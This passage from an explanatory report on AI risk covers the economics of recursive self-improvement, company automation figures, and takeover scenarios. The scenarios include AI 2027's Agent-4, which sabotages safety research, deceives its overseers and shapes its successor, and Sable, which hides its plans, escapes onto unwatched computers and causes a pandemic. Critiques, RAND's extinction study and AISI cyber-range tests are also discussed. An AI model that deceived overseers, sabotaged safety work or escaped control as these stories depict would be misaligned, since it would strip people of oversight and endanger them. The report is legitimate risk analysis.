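The starting pace could be higher. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. At the low end, though, r has to stay above 1 while software becomes a million times better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. That is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency, while a millionfold improvement would take 20.

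Cunningham and colleagues also show a simple way to estimate r. If software and research effort have both been growing steadily, r is the growth rate of one divided by the growth rate of the other. They assume that each has tripled every year, which puts r at exactly 1. But they list several estimates of how fast software has improved, and these give very different values:

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | r if research effort tripled each year |
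|---|---|---|
| Basic training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Basic training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Basic training, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Forethought has also published forecasts of how far and how fast such a takeoff would go. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five AI company employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Ho and Whitfill's estimates draw on some historical data, but those data come from human researchers who had more chips to work with every year, whereas the model applies the result to AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

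### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If AI supplied a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

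Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If L is the number of researchers, X the number of experiments and both matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research effort R is

R = (½L^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Let L and X both start at 1. If L rises to 1,000 while X stays the same, the result depends almost entirely on σ:

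| Can researchers replace experiments? | σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | Infinite | 500-fold |
| Fairly easily | 2 | 270-fold |
| Partly | 1 | 32-fold |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2-fold |

In the last row, even a billion researchers could raise research effort to little more than double its original level, so the feedback soon dies out. When σ is 1, research effort grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

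Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also argues that the simple model will overstate the case for a takeoff if experiments matter and better software does not much reduce the compute they need. But better software may reduce it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If software that is twice as good also allows twice as many experiments, both inputs grow together and the condition is again that r is greater than 1.

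Better software may let researchers run more experiments with the same computing power, depending on how large a useful experiment must be. Researchers can often predict how a big model will perform by training a series of small ones, and if that remains true, they can run more experiments as software improves. But some methods work well only in very large models, and if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, better software won't increase their number. Chan and colleagues say the limited data would then rule out a takeoff driven by software alone.

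The main empirical study is Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They looked at how changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power affected research, since a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy more of whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give some research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

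A shortage of chips could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this pattern, in which a model's capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If T stops at 100, capability rises with A until A reaches 100, then stays at 10,000 however much the algorithms improve. The real limit may be less strict, because companies have been buying more chips every year and so had good reason to look for methods that suit large models. AIs with a fixed number of chips would look for different methods.

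Experiments and training also take time, and a large training run can last three months or more. If software quality initially doubles every 7.6 months (threefold annual progress) and r is 1.2, each doubling after the first eight takes less than three months. From then on, the model requires AIs to improve the software faster than anyone can train a new system from scratch. Developers might avoid this limit by improving an existing system or by training more efficiently. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite only if the time needed to complete the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. He finds such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but he also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, which could still be much too fast for governments to follow.

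### What AI companies have measured

In 2023, Anthropic staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their own files. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding agents took over much of this work, sometimes writing whole files. By May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved, up from a few percent in January 2025. The average engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This does not mean that progress was eight times as fast, because AI can make code longer as well as better.

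Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure research more directly, by estimating the share of the company's AI research and development that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The company used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the result.

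If AI did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74 percent, the work as a whole would go only about 35 percent faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). On the same assumptions, AI would have to lead half the work for progress to double. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because some of what AI does may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

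Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. This matters because people who expect AI research to keep depending on humans often say that AI lacks "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI, the research centre that helped publish Chan and colleagues' paper. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's newest model also fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

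OpenAI's spending on AI use by its researchers has grown much faster than its published results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's AI use, which he reads as rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, with most of the rise after July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At $150 an hour, $600 would buy four hours of a human researcher's time. The spending shows that OpenAI thinks the help is worth paying for, but not how much it speeds up research.

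### Results from tests outside the companies

PostTrainBench gives an AI agent a publicly available model and scores how much the agent can improve it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reports that the best score rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 44.7 percent in August 2026. The winning system, Locus, ran on Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 34.1 percent without Locus's software. With more computing power, Locus also produced a better version of one model than the model's human developers had released. That model was very small by current standards, so the result does not show that agents could improve the largest ones.

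Volunteers had made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR tested whether six AI models could speed it up further. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each additional 1 percent of speed had taken the volunteers about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, much of it spent on ideas that failed. The AI models had up to $10,000 to spend and made only small contributions.

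In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot can fill a basket in minutes, but it is of little use once those branches are bare. A company that starts using agents may therefore see only a brief burst of improvements, unless each new model can make improvements that the previous one couldn't.

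If AI were making AI research much faster, scores on measures of AI capability should eventually rise faster too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

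Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying effective computation by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year and that pace doubled, so that they improved ninefold a year, the index would gain about seven more points each year. Its rise since GPT-5 makes a doubling that lasted all year unlikely, unless something else slowed down at the same time. But a doubling that began in the summer of 2026 would have added only a point or two by September, too little to distinguish from noise.

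METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Much of this apparent acceleration came before AI agents did a large part of AI research. The time horizon also became hard to measure just as agents began to do so. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above that length unreliable because it has too few long tasks. This measure could therefore miss a further acceleration.

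### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Nine economists and METR researchers combined such figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They chose this question over whether recursive self-improvement has begun because some people use that term for any feedback and others only for full automation.

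Their test multiplies r by the increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and by the number of points gained from better algorithms. The feedback sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. If r is 1 and better algorithms add the 6.5 points described above, the threshold is a 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, increase in research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if the new model made its research about 15 percent more productive than the old one did.

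Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually increases by about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a ninefold increase.

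To see what 9 percent means, suppose researchers make algorithms 10 percent more efficient. The index rises by 0.6 points, research effort rises by between 5 and 6 percent, and algorithms eventually improve by about the same amount. That improvement leads to another of about 3 percent, and each later round is smaller. Together, the rounds add up to more than twice the original improvement. Feedback below the threshold can therefore make AI progress considerably faster while people keep adding chips and researchers, but progress cannot keep accelerating without them.

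The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. It relies on employees' opinions of their own productivity, and technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would work out to 2 to 4 percent per point. It also measures only people's productivity, while research depends on chips too.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity rose by half over the first ten points and then went from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the last six, each of those six would have added almost 18 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

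The threshold is uncertain too. If software has been improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate, then r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would be enough to make the feedback self-sustaining. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The finding that feedback was not yet self-sustaining is best read as tentative, because it compares a rough estimate with an uncertain threshold.

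AI companies have better figures internally, but nobody has published how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Both papers say this is one of the most useful things to know, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it.

In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computation would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave an 8 percent chance. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has become more confident of an early takeoff. The title of its November 2026 update, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

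### Faster at some kinds of work than others

A rapid improvement in AI research need not make AI better at everything. Some parts of the research are much easier to automate than others, and the harder parts can limit overall progress. If training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, training still costs half as much as before, and improving the free step further saves nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then slows until somebody improves the remaining step.

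Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help AIs improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help them do most other jobs. The narrow abilities could improve explosively while the broad ones do not, because agents can quickly check a change to a program. They think this is more likely in the near term, but acknowledge that a narrow system might discover a way for AIs to learn new jobs quickly.

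Progress could also become much faster in every field without any explosion in AI itself. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the total thinking done by AIs is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Once AIs do as much research as people, total research effort will start to grow at close to the AIs' rate, whatever the value of r. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument depends on AIs being able to replace human researchers in most fields, and slow experiments would limit the speedup in many of those fields.

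An acceleration confined to software would matter a great deal for a takeover, because most of the openings on Byrnes's list are digital. Chan and colleagues suggest that defenders could keep up in this area, since the advances that help an AI find flaws in computers also help people repair them. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

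## Takeover scenarios and feasibility studies

Faster AI research would make AI more capable, but it would not put an AI in charge. Some writers have told stories that trace, step by step, how an AI could get from a company's data centre to control of the world. If each step could follow from the one before it, the story shows that takeover is conceivable. Writing down the steps also raises questions that a general argument can skip, such as who would repair the power lines once the people were gone.

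A story cannot establish that its path is likely, because each added detail could turn out differently. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the four links of the general argument have a combined chance of about 41 percent. A story with eight steps has a 17 percent chance (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and one with 12 has 7 percent, although many readers will find the longer story more convincing. A low figure for one story is not reassuring by itself, because ten mutually exclusive stories with a 3 percent chance each would add up to 30 percent. Nobody can list all the possible stories, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

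### The race ending of AI 2027

The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, called "race", AI takes over.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 by September 2027. Each is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. As a result, Agent-4 cares about advancing AI research and treats its other instructions as annoying constraints. It also runs the company's computer security.

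OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. But they have no proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. At the end of 2027, people could probably still switch it off, so it avoids an open coup and makes itself useful. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI convinces China's leaders that America is doing the same. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of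 robot factories.

In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty centred on a shared successor, Consensus-1. Both governments believe it will serve their people, but it serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it. By 2030 its factories have run out of room. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

AI 2027 puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control at about December 2027, two and a half years before extinction. In the scenario, hardly anyone notices the loss of control, because the economy is booming and the AI seems to be on their side. Some readers may find the final step, extinction by biological weapons, implausible, but humanity has already lost control by then.

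The story's plausibility therefore depends mostly on four earlier steps: the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 passes on its goals without being caught, officials trust Agent-5, and the Chinese and American AIs make a deal with each other instead of with people. According to AI 2027, the third step would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

Several defences in the story fail. In August 2027, OpenBrain and the government agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but nobody uses it against Agent-4. Britain's AI safety institute may test OpenBrain's models before release, but OpenBrain decides that this does not cover models it uses internally. Weaker AIs check Agent-4's work and report some of its lies, but the company ignores the warnings. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses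 because his side is winning.

People make these decisions and could decide otherwise. In the second ending, the same committee votes the other way and humans stay in control. The authors say they explored many other branches and are not particularly attached to the takeover branch. They wrote it in detail because they would have learned much less from a story that stopped at "the AI finds a way to win".

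### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They do not offer it as a prediction. A fictional company called Galvanic has trained an AI called Sable, which has long-term memory, reasons in a form that people cannot read, and becomes more capable as it runs on more chips. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on a huge number of chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis.

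That night, Sable works out that it could pursue its own aims better with more resources and fewer restrictions. It hides this from Galvanic and arranges its thinking so that further training will carry its plan into the versions Galvanic sells. Copies working for different customers begin to cooperate, which lets Sable get a copy of itself out of the company and onto computers that nobody is watching.

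After escaping, Sable acquires money and gets people to do its physical work, many of them without knowing who they are working for. It then causes a pandemic whose victims later develop cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and give it more and more computing power, and robots replace the workers who died. Sable makes itself far more intelligent only near the end, after working out how to do so without changing its goals. By then people cannot resist it.

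Sable's rise depends on its escape and on a sudden jump in ability during one night, the kind of discontinuity that Collier said the book needed. Galvanic cannot read Sable's reasoning and does not notice a copy leaving. The companies that rent out computers do not ask who their customer is, and no AI of similar ability is looking for Sable. Later, the people treating the sick do not connect the disease with the system offering to cure it.

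Tighter security around Sable's files might have stopped it, since everything after the first night depends on its escape. Such security wouldn't stop Agent-5, because OpenBrain and the government install it themselves. An independent AI that people could trust would help against both, but neither story includes one.

### Buterin's reply: defenders get better technology too

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, thinks such a defence is possible. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and disputes its ending. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, although medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings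 with sensors, lamps and filters.

He starts with pathogens. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would reduce infection indoors. Automatic tests could tell people within hours that they were infected, and machines that read genetic material from the air could detect a new virus before anyone knew what to look for. Drugs could make the immune system more resistant in general. Buterin gives rough figures for how far such measures might reduce transmission:

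4 (cleaner air) × 3 (early warning) × 1.5 (stronger immunity) = 18

In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nothing impedes the spread. If that number were divided by 18, each case would infect one person or fewer, so the disease would die out.

The calculation assumes that the measures work everywhere. Suppose instead that they cover a fraction *c* of the situations in which the disease could spread and do nothing in the rest. An infection that would otherwise have spread to R₀ people now spreads to

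R₀ × (1 − *c* + *c*/18)

If R₀ is 15 and *c* is 90 percent, each case still infects 2.25 others, so the epidemic grows. Stopping it would take coverage of almost 99 percent. For a virus with an R₀ of 3, roughly that of the first strain of COVID, about 71 percent would be enough. The equipment could therefore prevent many pandemics at coverage levels far too low to stop the worst ones, and an attacker would choose among the worst. The formula ignores early detection, which could still give people time to isolate themselves.

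Buterin also suggests more speculative defences, such as a wearable device that makes and injects a treatment for whatever its owner has just caught. He concedes that his measures do not address mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, but he doubts that either could give an AI a sudden, clean victory. He also thinks defenders do not have to guarantee their own survival, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

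On hacking, he disagrees with the common view that attackers will always find another way in. A superintelligent system for finding software flaws would be devastating if only attackers had it, but if everyone had it, developers could find and fix the flaws before releasing their programs. He expects flaws to persist where people have trouble stating what a program should do or prefer more features to better security. Neither should apply to the machinery that keeps people alive. The scenario also assumes 100 million copies of a superintelligence thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write secure code, he says, people should reconsider whether superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

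To counter persuasion, he proposes that people have AIs of their own. In Taiwan, an app called Message Checker already scans messages on a user's phone for scams and rumours. A more capable version could warn its owner about manipulation, so a superintelligent persuader would face a person assisted by a slightly less intelligent AI. Giving everyone one would take a long time, but if a small number of politicians, civil servants and programmers make the decisions that matter, he thinks it would be enough to give it to them first.

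Buterin says the defence depends on three conditions. Local authorities outside the leading AI's control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable their systems all at once, and it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare. In AI 2027, all three conditions have failed by mid-2030. They would have to hold before the AI became every government's adviser and continue to hold afterwards.

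This limits what his reply shows about disempowerment. A population with excellent air filters may survive a biological attack, and the prospect of survivors may deter one. But Consensus-1 already runs the economy, the military and the media, so it would stay in charge if it failed or abandoned an attack. His measures protect human control only if people also keep their own armies, computers and sources of information.

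### Who would control the second-strongest AI?

In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Kokotajlo conceded that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that real events would probably be messier than the quick extermination in his story. But he said that in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The second-strongest AI, which belongs to DeepCent, is also misaligned because DeepCent has been racing just as hard. The smaller American companies have merged with the leader or gone out of business.

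Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that the filters, tests and secure programs would come from AI. If the best systems are all working together against people, they can fail to invent whatever would stop them, or supply a version that doesn't work. So the phrase "the second-strongest AI" carries two unstated assumptions, that a second AI is strong enough and that it is on humanity's side.

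Kokotajlo thinks that even an aligned AI would lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's model of self-accelerating software, replied that six months matters little when rolling out equipment takes years. Who is right depends on how fast the physical economy is growing by then. If the economy doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's industrial capacity and might well hold out. If it doubles every month, the rival has less than 2 percent.

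Davidson also doubted that an AI could withhold defences without being caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ways to protect people, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo compared this with public pressure on OpenAI today. He said outside experts could list many things the company should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but the public has not concluded that it is evil even though it does few of them. He expects an AI to get away with funding every defensive project except the ones that would work. Lukas Finnveden, who also works on AI risk, thought the comparison too pessimistic if the company's whole staff wanted the projects done, because they would have far more influence over their own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed, but expects the company's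 leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to suspect it.

They also disagreed about whether several misaligned AIs would combine against people. Finnveden expected them to, because together they could overthrow humanity and divide the resources. Davidson pointed out that any one of them could betray the others to humans for a reward, and that people can back their promises with courts and contracts, which AIs planning a coup would lack. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people could not enforce an agreement with a superintelligence or even check that it was keeping its side. Finnveden put the chance that people would make a generous offer below 50%, even if one would save them. Davidson answered that a small group could, on its own, offer enough to an AI with modest wants.

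Yudkowsky objected that even if a defensive AI can be built, someone must agree to pay for it before a disaster. By 2025, some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. Buterin would agree that defense takes effort. He admits that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic on a short timetable in today's world, and uses them because AI 2027 assumes far better technology.

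His reply is strongest where several capable AIs exist and at least one of them is trustworthy. He acknowledges that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, which is why he considers a race to build a single dominant "good" AI dangerous. So he and Kokotajlo disagree less about whether filters work than about who could install them. Kokotajlo asked him to write an alternative to AI 2027 in which defenders build their tools in time, and predicted that he would find it hard. Such a story would be useful for the same reason as the original, because it would have to specify who builds each defence, when, and with which AI.

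### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer led a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician that started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. Scenario writers, by contrast, try to make a disaster plausible. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

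RAND researchers examined three threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three routes to nuclear war that they considered: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive officials with propaganda or false data, or it might break into the systems that control the weapons. They concluded that none of these would cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, the smoke would be less than the ash from the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not ruin all usable farmland.

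The team could not rule out a combination of pathogens, but communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The AI would then have to find those communities and kill them by other means, probably with robots, while the people who maintained its machines were dying.

Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, though they could not say what an AI would contribute that a human group could not. The AI would also have to hide an enormous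 industrial operation from international monitoring.

An attacker could combine these methods. A pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving communities, and a small remaining population might die out in the next natural disaster.

The study concluded that none of the three threats would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody intended it, and that even then the attacker would face major constraints. Vermeer calls causing extinction very hard but not completely impossible. The findings weakened the original hypothesis, since the team could not rule out one of the three threats and accepted another as real. The study is reassuring because an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough.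 The team thought an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but found it plausible that somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

### Does the RAND result apply to disempowerment?

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025), a campaign group objects that an AI need not limit itself to three methods that people already know. The objection has some merit, but it makes the claim of danger impossible to test, because a study can examine only methods that somebody can name.

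The group also objects to treating extermination as the goal, since people who seize power rarely kill everyone they mean to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the population. An AI that had gained control could take its time doing anything else it wanted, including exterminating humanity.

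The example shows that forcing a surrender can require little killing, but the bombing was not the only cause. German troops had already invaded, and the Dutch expected more cities to be bombed. An AI would likewise need forces to back its threats. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting. Disempowerment is permanent by definition, so an AI would have to leave nobody able to reverse it.

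Applied to disempowerment, RAND's list becomes shorter:

| What an AI needs for extinction, according to RAND | Does disempowerment require it? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing human extinction | No. Any aim that leads it to take permanent control is enough. |
| Control of key physical systems | Partly. It needs enough to defeat or deter resistance. |
| The ability to survive without human maintainers | No, as long as people keep working for it. |
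| The ability to persuade or deceive people | Yes, until they can no longer resist. |

Much of RAND's scepticism rests on the difficulty of reaching every island and bunker, which an AI would not need to do if it only wanted to rule. It would still need to gain control of weapons and industry without anyone noticing, so the study's doubts about that still apply. A separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The definition covers temporary as well as permanent failures, and the study recommends emergency plans for them.

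### Could AI run the world's machines without people?

The third item on RAND's list also matters for what happens after a takeover. People who doubt that AI would kill everyone often say that it would destroy itself by doing so, because nobody would be left to operate power stations and chip factories. According to The Sociable, RAND's report says that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

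One answer is that the AI waits a few decades until robots can replace people. Byrnes believes that AIs could kill everyone first and rebuild industry afterwards. He adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that the difference matters little, since both scenarios end in doom.

His view is easier to judge if we separate keeping existing machines running from making new ones. Chips last for years. Suppose an AI had the world's stock at the end of 2025, enough for the 6 to 48 million copies calculated earlier, and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year. After 20 years it would still have 12 percent of the chips, which could run between 700,000 and 6 million human-level AIs. The AI could therefore spend decades rebuilding a chip industry after humans were gone. Byrnes's quick extinction scenario and the slower one may need the same decades of construction, but in his the construction happens after the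 extinction.

The first weeks would be the hardest, because electricity grids need constant attention and most data centres would lose power soon after their operators died. An AI could prepare by giving a few sites their own power supply. Running 10,000 copies of the AI would take between about 3,000 and 20,000 H100s, which would use roughly 5 to 28 megawatts including servers and cooling, so a large solar farm with batteries could support them. The AI would also need robots that could replace cables, repair pumps, scavenge parts from abandoned buildings and repair one another.

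No robots can yet do all of that without human help. Byrnes expects his new kind of AI to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot as quickly as a person can. If he is right, the AI could use whatever robots people had already built. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND has warned that "millions of proliferated robots are a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". But a robot made to carry boxes may lack the hands or the strength to repair a transformer, however good its software is.

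In AI 2027, superintelligences build a robot economy before humans go extinct, and the buildup takes about two years. They convert existing factories to make robots, as governments converted car factories to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and the robots then build better factories. By the end of 2028 they are making a million robots a month. AI 2027 assumes that a fully automated economy of this kind would double in about a year, compared with about 20 years for the human economy. Its main evidence is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and it also cites plants and insects, which can double in weeks.

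The comparison with a car factory leaves out most of the work, because a car factory does not make its own machine tools, steel or electricity, and a robot economy would have to make all of them. The world's buildings and machines are worth roughly four times what the world produces in a year. If all production went into copying them, the stock would double in about three years. To double it in one year, the AIs would have to make industry about three times as productive. That is a much smaller leap than some others in the scenario, but every part of the supply chain would still have to keep up, and shortages of copper or transformers could slow everything down.

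A million robots a month is also small compared with the human workforce. If output had been doubling every year and continued to do so, the zones would have made about 50 million robots by mid-2030, when Consensus-1 attacks. Even if each robot worked day and night and replaced four people, together they would replace fewer than a tenth of the world's more than three billion workers. With output doubling every three months, the total would be about 280 million robots, enough to replace a third of human workers or more. An AI could manage with fewer workers because it would need only the industries that supply power, chips and machines, not farms, schools or hospitals. But those industries are some of the most complicated in the world, and a single missing chemical can stop a chip factory.

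How soon an AI could do without people therefore remains uncertain by decades, but the timing affects the risk of extinction much more than the risk of losing control. In AI 2027's economic zones, displaced workers build the factories for very high salaries while Agent-5 directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. As long as the AI depends on these workers, they could stop it by going on strike, so it has a strong reason to keep them willing to work.

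## Experiments on the abilities a takeover would need

The stories of Sable and Agent-5 assume that an AI can get past computer security and win people's trust. Researchers can test existing models for weaker versions of these abilities. For example, they can give a model a simulated network to break into, or a stranger to persuade, and count how often it succeeds.

### Breaking into simulated networks

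The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, imitation computer networks that an AI can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

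By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to take over Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as reliable, because a model that succeeds 3 times out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

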